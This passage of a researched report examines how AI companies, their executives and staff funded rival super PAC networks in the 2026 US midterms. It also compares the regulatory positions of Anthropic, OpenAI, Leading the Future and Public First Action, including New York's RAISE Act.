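The gifts could also influence elections without being spent on them. Transformer argued in April that belief in Anthropic's backing had made Public First Action look like a credible rival to Leading the Future. It thought this could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted stronger rules. It suggested that without Anthropic's money for campaigns, the group might turn out to be "a paper tiger". The super PACs had spent $3.48 million on elections by then and $26.4 million by December, so other donors did step in. Because those donors are anonymous, it is hard to know whether Anthropic's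 example persuaded them.

### What Anthropic's executives and staff gave

The ban on political contributions by federal contractors does not stop their employees from giving their own money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First PAC $1 million on 4 May, about three weeks after the restriction on the company's gift became public. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the committee's filing for the second quarter, also lists gifts from five other Anthropic employees in June:

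- Peter Lofgren gave $999,900.
- Shauna Kravec gave $500,000.
- Jan Leike gave $400,000.
- Nicholas Joseph gave $250,000.
- Adam Jermyn gave $5,000.

Those five gifts add up to $2,154,900. With Amodei's, people at Anthropic gave $3.15 million of the $3.41 million that Public First PAC raised in the quarter. Nearly all the rest came from Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

The restriction on Anthropic's corporate gifts does not cover this money, and much of it went into election spending. Public First PAC began the quarter with about $446,000, and Amodei's was the only sizeable gift it received before 8 June. By 3 June it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, so at least $850,000 of that came from Amodei. On 12 June, the day after Kravec's gift, it sent the group another $2 million. Jobs and Democracy spent most of its money on Bores, who lost his primary later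 that month. Public First PAC raised almost nothing in the third quarter.

These six gifts came from individuals, but Citation Needed lists them under "Anthropic PBC" and describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. Known gifts from Anthropic's staff make up about 11% of what the three super PACs raised. The company may have supplied as much as 40% of the nonprofit's income, but under a condition that keeps the money out of the super PACs.

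Employees also gave elsewhere. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a tally from mid-October, counted $5.29 million in personal donations to candidates and committees involved in the AI fight:

| Recipients | Gifts from Anthropic staff |
|---|---|
| Public First PAC | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC, another super PAC that supported Bores | $0.79 million |
| Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values | $0.21 million |
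| Candidates' own campaigns | $0.78 million |
| AnthroPAC, the company's corporate PAC | $0.36 million |

Six people account for 78% of the total through their gifts to super PACs alone: Amodei, Joseph, Kravec, Leike, Lofgren and Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher who gave Dream NYC $790,000.

The gifts to candidates came from a much larger group of employees, many of whom gave the $7,000 maximum. Bores received $263,000, Scott Wiener in California $202,000 and Manny Rutinel in Colorado $192,000. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argued that such gifts help a campaign in ways super PAC money can't. The candidate decides how to spend them, and in the weeks before an election broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates, which super PACs don't get.

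These donors may believe in stronger AI rules, or hope to help the company they work for and may own shares in, or both. Donations from employees of rival companies help to separate these motives, because those employees have no obvious stake in Anthropic's success. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000 while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Many people who build AI evidently want it regulated more, whoever employs them. But Anthropic's staff gave Bores far more, with 45 of them donating a total of $254,000 by the end of June.

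Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, gave to Republicans. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor. In *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, Shultz (2026) had found only three earlier federal donations by Brown, none to a Republican. Brown's wife, the investor Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

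Shultz saw these donations as part of an effort to win the Trump administration's favour. The gift to Blackburn is poor evidence for that, since she had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and Public First Action also supported her. The much larger gift to the Senate Leadership Fund fits his reading better, because that group works to elect Republican senators whatever their views on AI, but it would also fit a sincere change in Brown's politics.

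Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on 3 April and planned to give to both parties, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that a bipartisan board oversees it. The $360,074 in Transformer's tally came from 384 contributions, including $5,000 each from the founders Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. That is enough to give about 70 candidates the maximum $5,000, but a new PAC must wait six months before giving that much, so AnthroPAC could give each candidate only $3,500 per election until October.

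No third gift from Anthropic to Public First Action had become public by early December. Reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*), so these totals may omit staff donations from October and November. Those reports might not show another corporate gift to the nonprofit, because the public learned of the first two from Anthropic's own announcements.

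## Leading the Future: donors, structure and ties to OpenAI

Public First Action's founders were responding to Leading the Future, a network that launched in August 2025. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, called it the first big AI super PAC. Its two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, come from opposite parties. Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. He was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC (Fortune, 2025). Moffatt ran the digital side of Mitt Romney's 2012 Republican presidential campaign.

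### Who gave the money

Two sources supplied almost all of the super PAC's income. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, according to federal records cited in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). Half of this arrived in the first quarter of 2026, when the firm and its founders were the only donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*), so the other half must date from 2025.

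| Donors (millions of dollars) | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Both sources | 50 | 25 | 75 |

According to some reports, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. That $50 million is already included in their firm's gifts, so adding it would count it twice.

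The network named other backers at its launch: Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and now runs the investment firm 8VC; Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies; and the AI search company Perplexity. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, put the super PAC's total income at $75 million in June 2026. The two main sources account for that total by themselves, so all the other donors together can't have given more than a few million dollars.

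### Money pledged, received and claimed

Some reported totals are much larger because they combine gifts with promises and treat one committee as the whole network. The Brennan Center described the 2025 launch as a plan for super PACs and nonprofits that expected to raise $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a later Wired report that the network started with about that much. But the super PAC received only about half as much in all of 2025. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders later gave $50 million, so the launch figure was probably the sum of those two commitments.

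In April 2026 Leading the Future announced a higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) credited the network with over $125 million. Koltai also cited $125 million, but as the amount that federal filings showed the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given.

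The super PAC's accounts don't support that reading. Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million by the autumn, so it would have had $73 million left if it had received $125 million. It held $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and just over $20 million after the election, according to Stan. Income of about $75 million fits those balances well. The higher figure may come from double counting, since federal reports can list a partnership's gift a second time under the partners' names. Counting the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders twice and adding the Brockmans' $25 million gives $125 million.

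About $65 million of the April claim therefore has no donor on the super PAC's public record. Leading the Future may have included in its total the Brockmans' second $25 million, which it had told the New York Times to expect by the end of March. The rest could be further pledges or money that went straight to affiliates, some of which don't disclose their donors. The same doubt applies to the "more than $200 million" that CNBC (2026) reported for the two rival networks in July, because the groups supplied those totals.

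Leading the Future raised little after March 2026. It paid for its summer and autumn campaigns mostly from money it already had.

### From the super PAC to its affiliates

Leading the Future mainly passes money on to other groups, which buy the ads. By the autumn it had sent $20 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, $10 million in the second, and the other $5 million probably in 2025. Judging from its March balance of $51 million, Leading the Future began 2026 with about $39 million, $11 million less than its donors gave it in 2025.

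Leading the Future also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level political committee. That transfer matters more than its size suggests, because the network objects to state AI laws. The other $9 million or so it paid out covered its own costs and any smaller transfers.

The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs issue ads. In 2025 it and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a message from Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, saying that Moffatt and Vlasto "run LTF which funds my crew".

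Build American AI has used tactics that make political advertising hard to trace. In June 2026 it admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X, after the journalist Taylor Lorenz and a watchdog, the Midas Project, exposed them. Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign, linked to the network, that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency that ran the campaign told her it reported directly to Vlasto.

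Both sides have a nonprofit whose donors can stay anonymous. But Think Big and American Mission got most of their money from a super PAC that discloses its donors, while Public First's super PACs got most of theirs from its nonprofit.

### The Delaware companies

It is harder to find out whom Think Big and American Mission pay. Since December 2025, American Mission has reported spending $17.4 million through a company called Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big has reported $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. These figures come from an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised in late October. The Intercept put the total at more than $30 million, though the two sums add up to $38.7 million. Think Big's payments exceed the $20 million it received from Leading the Future, so it must have had other income or a later transfer.

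Both companies are new and registered in Delaware, which requires companies to disclose little about their owners. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) that the two registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official locations. The super PACs say the payments cover everything from media placement to ad production and consulting.

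Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, filed a complaint about the arrangement with the Federal Election Commission on 5 May 2026. By then Lantern had received over $6.4 million, or 96.8% of Think Big's reported spending, and Summit Ridge had received over $4.1 million, or 94.4% of American Mission's. The group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argued that companies formed a few weeks before the ads began could not have supplied such a range of services themselves. It concluded that they were passing the money to established firms whose names the super PACs should have disclosed.

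The law allows subcontracting. A committee that hires a real consulting firm can usually report the payment to that firm without listing the firm's subcontractors. The complaint therefore depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real businesses that deal with the super PACs at arm's length. Their shared registration date, mail-centre addresses and near-total share of the spending suggest that they are not, though none of this proves who did the work.

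Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal. Nobody has ruled on whether they are, because the commission lacks the quorum to act on complaints. Campaign Legal Center suspected that the hidden firms wanted to avoid being linked to an unpopular cause, or to a network that works for both parties, since most political consultants work for only one. The secrecy also makes it harder to investigate whether a super PAC is coordinating with a candidate. Investigators look for consultants who work for both, and they can't find them in reports that name only Lantern and Summit Ridge.

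### Whether it is "OpenAI's super PAC"

Journalists and critics often attribute Leading the Future to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the first candidates the group helped to win as "pro-OpenAI lawmakers". The New York Times more carefully called the network "aligned with OpenAI", but it also described the contest with Public First as effectively a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*. The Tech Oversight Project said that Brockman had founded the super PAC as well as funding it.

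The phrase is wrong about where the money came from. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no corporate PAC. It said that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal and that "no outside political group" spoke for the company. The known donor totals support the claim about super PACs, since the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz account for nearly all of Leading the Future's income. If the phrase has to name the largest donor, "Andreessen Horowitz's super PAC" would be more accurate, because the firm and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans. OpenAI is only one of the firm's many investments that AI rules would affect.

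The distinction between a company's gift and an executive's matters because a company has to authorise and pay for its own gifts but has no say over what its president does with his own money. Still, Brockman's interests overlap with OpenAI's, since he co-founded the company and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. His political giving also extends beyond AI groups. Tech Policy Press noted that he and his wife gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

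The evidence that OpenAI had influence is stronger. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future, its affiliated super PACs and Build American AI. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he also chose Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the group had consulted Lehane at the start and that he was not currently involved. In its June statement, OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", but did not mention Lehane's part in the launch.

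Leamer's messages are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. On 3 May he told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he said "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been speaking loosely and counting Brockman's gift to the super PAC as OpenAI's. That would make the statements about money consistent, but it would mean that a senior figure in the network saw OpenAI as one of its backers. Because Build American AI's donors are secret, outsiders can't check the denials about it.

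The network's policies also moved towards OpenAI's position and away from that of its largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, though Gizmodo noted that the group had criticised a requirement for outside audits of advanced models. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against Alex Bores, who co-wrote it. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both laws. OpenAI may have influenced the network's change, or both may have been responding to the same public pressure. The network continued to support candidates who opposed strict rules.

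### Brockman's retreat and Altman's verdict

At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the public statement for them, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The promised second gift had not arrived in the first half of 2026. The public learned of his decision only on 30 September, when the New York Times published the message. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some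 of the group's spending decisions.

The Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC that Democratic organisers founded to oppose Leading the Future, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal. It has an interest in saying so, but Brockman also wrote in his message that the effect on staff troubled him. In July, some OpenAI staff promised the Alliance over $200,000 of their own money, as Stan also noted. That is about 1% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, but it shows that a personal donation from a company's president doesn't necessarily reflect what its employees want.

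Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the AI industry's political spending in an interview with Politico in early October. The title of InoSMI's Russian translation, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), includes his judgement that the spending was clearly not working. He was criticising the effectiveness of the spending on both Anthropic's side and Leading the Future's, without saying that the aims were wrong.

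Later that month Rozen contrasted Brockman's donation with his public support for safeguards. Brockman and five other technology executives had signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump that commits their companies to work with independent auditors and to prevent their AI tools from hacking into other systems. Leading the Future opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public wanted.

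The two positions are easier to reconcile than Blaettler's criticism implies. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and a person can promise to take precautions while opposing laws that would compel everyone to take them. So his signature on a voluntary agreement is weak evidence that he wants binding rules. His $25 million gift to a group that helps elect opponents of strict rules is better evidence of what he was willing to fund. His spokesperson declined to comment on the donations.

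The distinction between company and personal money also matters in comparisons with Anthropic. Anthropic is by far the bigger corporate donor, but it barred the use of its gifts in elections. The Brockmans put no known restriction on theirs, so they have supplied much more money that could pay for campaign ads than Anthropic's executives and staff have.

### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta, the owner of Facebook, also runs its own super PACs. It set up two in 2025, the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and later added Forge the Future Project to support Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to support Democrats. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million through them, mainly on state races. That is nearly as much as Leading the Future has received from all its donors, and unlike the Brockmans' gift, the money comes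 from the company itself.

Innovation Council Action has closer ties to the White House. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, backs the group, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help or oppose. The Next Web reported pledges of around $100 million and donors including the Winklevoss twins, who founded a cryptocurrency exchange, and people around Elon Musk's company xAI. Axios found that the group is registered as a 501(c)(4), although The Next Web counted it among the super PACs, so there is no public list of gifts to check against the $100 million.

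## What laws the two sides want

The two super PAC networks disagree about how much a federal AI law should demand of developers, and about whether states should keep their powers until Congress passes one. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation as long as Congress takes the lead, and Public First Action accepts that a federal law could one day override state laws. Both want protections for children online. Coverage often divides them into supporters and opponents of regulation, but those labels don't fit either side well. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quoted Morten Bay of the University of Southern California, who thought the core divide was "whether you're for or against it".

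### Leading the Future's national framework

Leading the Future promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda" at its launch, according to the press release in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Fortune expected the group to follow David Sacks, the White House adviser, on regulation. The group's mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, commits it to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

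The group has been more specific about state laws. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025) described the group's demand for a single federal policy that would override them. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the group, later told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he added after the New York primary that the framework should have "strong and smart guardrails".

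None of these statements specifies a test that a developer would have to run, a document it would have to publish or a penalty it would have to pay. The network's endorsements give a better idea of what it would accept. It has endorsed the final version of New York's RAISE Act and, apart from its outside audits, Illinois's SB 315. A federal law based on those endorsements would require disclosure but probably not audits, and would stop states from adding further requirements. The network may want even less regulation than that, since a group can tolerate a state law it failed to stop and still hope for a lighter federal one.

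"Anti-regulation" is therefore too strong a description of Leading the Future's stated aims. But its only firm commitment is to uniformity, which a very weak national law would provide just as well as a strict one.

### Public First Action's conditions for preemption

Public First Action is more specific about what developers should do. The Texas Tribune found three priorities on its website: preserving states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers who expose dangerous activity at AI companies, and requiring developers of advanced models to tell lawmakers and other authorities in advance what they are doing. Advance notice would go further than most transparency rules, which let a company publish its safety documents on the day it releases a model.

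The group also favours limits on exports of advanced AI chips. In February 2026 its Republican super PAC ran ads supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to the chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Export controls impose no safety duties on American AI developers, so a politician can support them and still want very light rules at home. The group's candidate questionnaire also covered domestic rules, with questions about transparency, child protection, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the division of power between Washington and the states.

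On that last subject, the group opposes attempts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Brad Carson, who runs it, told CNBC that with a "comprehensive federal approach to these problems", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Carson also leads a separate advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Our Priorities* opposes preemption "until and unless" strong federal guardrails are in place.

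Public First Action's first ad suggests that Carson meant it. The ad supported two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second was meant to write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his executive order against state AI laws. Blackburn's office has published a draft that appears to be this bill. It would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI, penalise companies that fail to take part, and make developers liable for harm to consumers and businesses. These duties are much heavier than any that Leading the Future has endorsed. A group that wanted to protect state laws in all circumstances would probably not have advertised in support of the bill.

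Both sides could therefore support the same national law in principle, if they agreed on what counts as an adequate federal standard. When a bipartisan House draft proposed such a compromise in June 2026, a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little. The order also matters, because if Congress overrides state laws first and leaves the federal standard for later, Leading the Future gets most of what it wants and Public First Action gets nothing. If Congress has to agree on a strong standard first, developers must comply with state laws in the meantime, perhaps for years.

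Members of Congress have the same disagreement. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he saw bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing".

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic now asks for more than the nonprofit it funds does. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law that dealt only with transparency. Developers would have to publish a plan for managing serious risks and a "system card" describing the tests and safeguards for each model they released. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, kept those duties and added outside checks and stronger enforcement (Anthropic, 2026).

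The framework would cover only companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers. A small company would be exempt even if its model were dangerous, though Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may make sense later, as training gets cheaper.

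Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results and, every six months, a report on the overall risk from their models, including those used only internally. They would also certify each year that they had followed their own safety plans. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to a government agency.

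Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, so the six-month deadline looks ambitious.

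The security rules would require developers to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outsiders and their own staff. Developers would have to hire or assign people to try to break into their systems, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found. A developer that skipped a required test or failed to report an incident would face civil penalties that rose with repeated violations and with its global revenue.

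Anthropic is least definite about the power to stop a release. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company called for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous models, beyond anything in current law or in the bills before Congress. The framework offers this as a set of possible approaches and allows lawmakers to begin with a lighter one. Under its main option, an agency could act in any of these cases:

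- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for each remedy, and could bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, the government could stop a model as dangerous only if the developer or an evaluator had already found it dangerous, so a timid or badly chosen evaluator could make the power useless.

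The framework's conditions for preemption are stricter than Carson's. Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions that the federal law takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. People could still sue under state law, and a company could not defend itself just by showing that it had complied with the federal rules.

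Anthropic's framework goes beyond the priorities on Public First Action's website by including compulsory evaluations, security duties, penalties tied to revenue and a power to stop releases. The group's first ad narrows the gap by promoting a senator's bill whose draft includes evaluations and liability, but an ad for one bill is a weaker commitment than a platform. Public First Action addresses a wider range of subjects, since its questionnaire covers children and jobs while Anthropic's framework deals only with catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses children and jobs separately in its *Policy*. Both organizations want chip export controls, and Anthropic would also tighten controls on the equipment used to make chips.

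In July Anthropic called the framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date", although New York's legislature had already passed a bill that was stronger in some respects.

### The two versions of the RAISE Act

State Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, before Bores entered the race for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

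The next table compares the New York State Senate's original bill (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), its amended law (*S. 8828*), and Anthropic's framework.

| | Bill the legislature passed | Law after Hochul's changes | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train advanced models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
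| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | "Significant" death, injury or damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Possible bans on further releases |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days |
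| Theft of a model that has hurt nobody yet | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Rises with revenue and repeated violations |

CNBC reported that Hochul weakened both the penalties and the reporting requirements. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. The new maximum would be a far smaller share of revenue for Anthropic or OpenAI.

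The reporting changes are more mixed. Hochul first proposed copying SB 53, California's law on transparency for advanced AI, almost word for word. Companies would have had 15 days to report an incident, and would have had to report it only if it had definitely happened. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But the final law counts far fewer events as incidents. If spies copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the original bill could have required a report within 72 hours. The final law requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's definition includes the theft itself, but with the longer deadline.

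The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original bill let the state attorney general seek a court order to enforce the ban. The final law requires a developer to publish and follow a detailed plan for handling catastrophic risks, but it does not forbid releasing a model that remains dangerous. The switch from computing costs to revenue also exempts companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little. Anthropic's test for research spending would partly close that gap.

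The amended law is stronger than the original in other ways. It covers smaller disasters, creates a state office that can write further reporting rules, and requires large developers to send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Gounardes called the amended version "the strongest law in the country". That may have been true of state laws at the time, though the amended version was weaker than the bill he had sponsored.

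Hochul justified the rewrite by saying the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Industry lobbyists had asked for a text closer to California's so that companies would face uniform rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). They got much of what they wanted. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the revenue threshold is identical to California's and that the new penalties are close to California's maximum of $1 million. Tech:NYC, a trade group, welcomed the result in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". This fits the pattern in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, which found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had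 become law.

### How Leading the Future could back the law and oppose Bores

In November 2025, before the rewrite, Leading the Future's leaders called the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" (Newsio, 2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that the group's ads against Bores began the same week Hochul proposed her changes. Those changes addressed both of the group's complaints. Removing the ban and cutting the fines made the law less burdensome, and bringing it close to California's reduced the patchwork.

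The group could then support the law without contradicting itself and still oppose Bores, who had wanted the stricter version and still did. He told City & State that New York had proved California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". A group content with rules like California's had good reason to keep him out of Congress, where he could have worked for stricter national rules.

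This explanation is incomplete. Micah Lasher, one of Bores's rivals for the seat, had also co-sponsored the Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, yet Leading the Future aimed its attacks at Bores. That choice would make more sense if the group wanted to make an example of the bill's best-known author than if it wanted to keep the Act's supporters out of Congress. The endorsement also came after the law's terms were settled, so the group gave up little by making it. It shows that Leading the Future can tolerate disclosure rules, but not that it would have supported them while they could still be defeated.

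### Where the four organisations stand

OpenAI's proposals are closer to Anthropic's than the rivalry between the two networks suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, identified the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably would keep developers that fell short from selling to the government. The institute objected that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Much the same objection applies to Anthropic's framework, whose evaluators would also need such methods. The companies differ most clearly over what happens to a developer that fails. Under OpenAI's gate it would lose government customers, while Anthropic's strongest option could keep its next model off the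 market.

The table shows the positions of all four organisations. A dash means an organisation took no clear position in the proposals and statements described above.

| Subject | Anthropic | Public First Action | Leading the Future | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rules for advanced AI | Yes, with detailed duties | Yes, if comprehensive | Yes, with few details | Yes, with detailed duties |
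| Overriding state laws | Only for functions covered by a federal law as strong as its framework | Only with adequate federal safeguards | Yes, to create a single standard | Supported the 2025 moratorium on state laws |
| Disclosure of risks | Yes | Yes, with advance notice to the authorities | Accepts New York's final rules | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Compulsory within six months | Advertised for a bill that appears to require evaluations | Its nonprofit criticised Illinois's audit requirement | Yes, through third-party audits |
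| Power to stop a dangerous release | Yes, with several options for its design | – | Opposed the RAISE Act with a ban and supported it without one | Proposes a condition on government purchases instead |
| Chip export controls | Tighter, including chipmaking equipment | Yes | – | – |
| State safety laws | Supports California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Defends states' authority in general | Supports the final RAISE Act and, through its nonprofit, SB 315 | Supports SB 315 |

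## What the money did in the 2026 elections

A candidate backed by a super PAC might have won anyway, so showing that the money caused the win requires estimating what would have happened without it. The spending can also influence other politicians, whoever wins, because they hope for the same help or fear the same attack. Any such effect will appear later in the bills they sponsor and the votes they cast, not in the election results.

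### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026 drew more AI money than any other race. Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up the seat, and Republicans have almost no chance there, so the primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. In November 2025, Leading the Future pledged to keep Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, from winning the seat, and meant the campaign as a warning to others. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quoted the group's earlier promise to "aggressively oppose" politicians nationwide who played "political games" with American leadership in AI.

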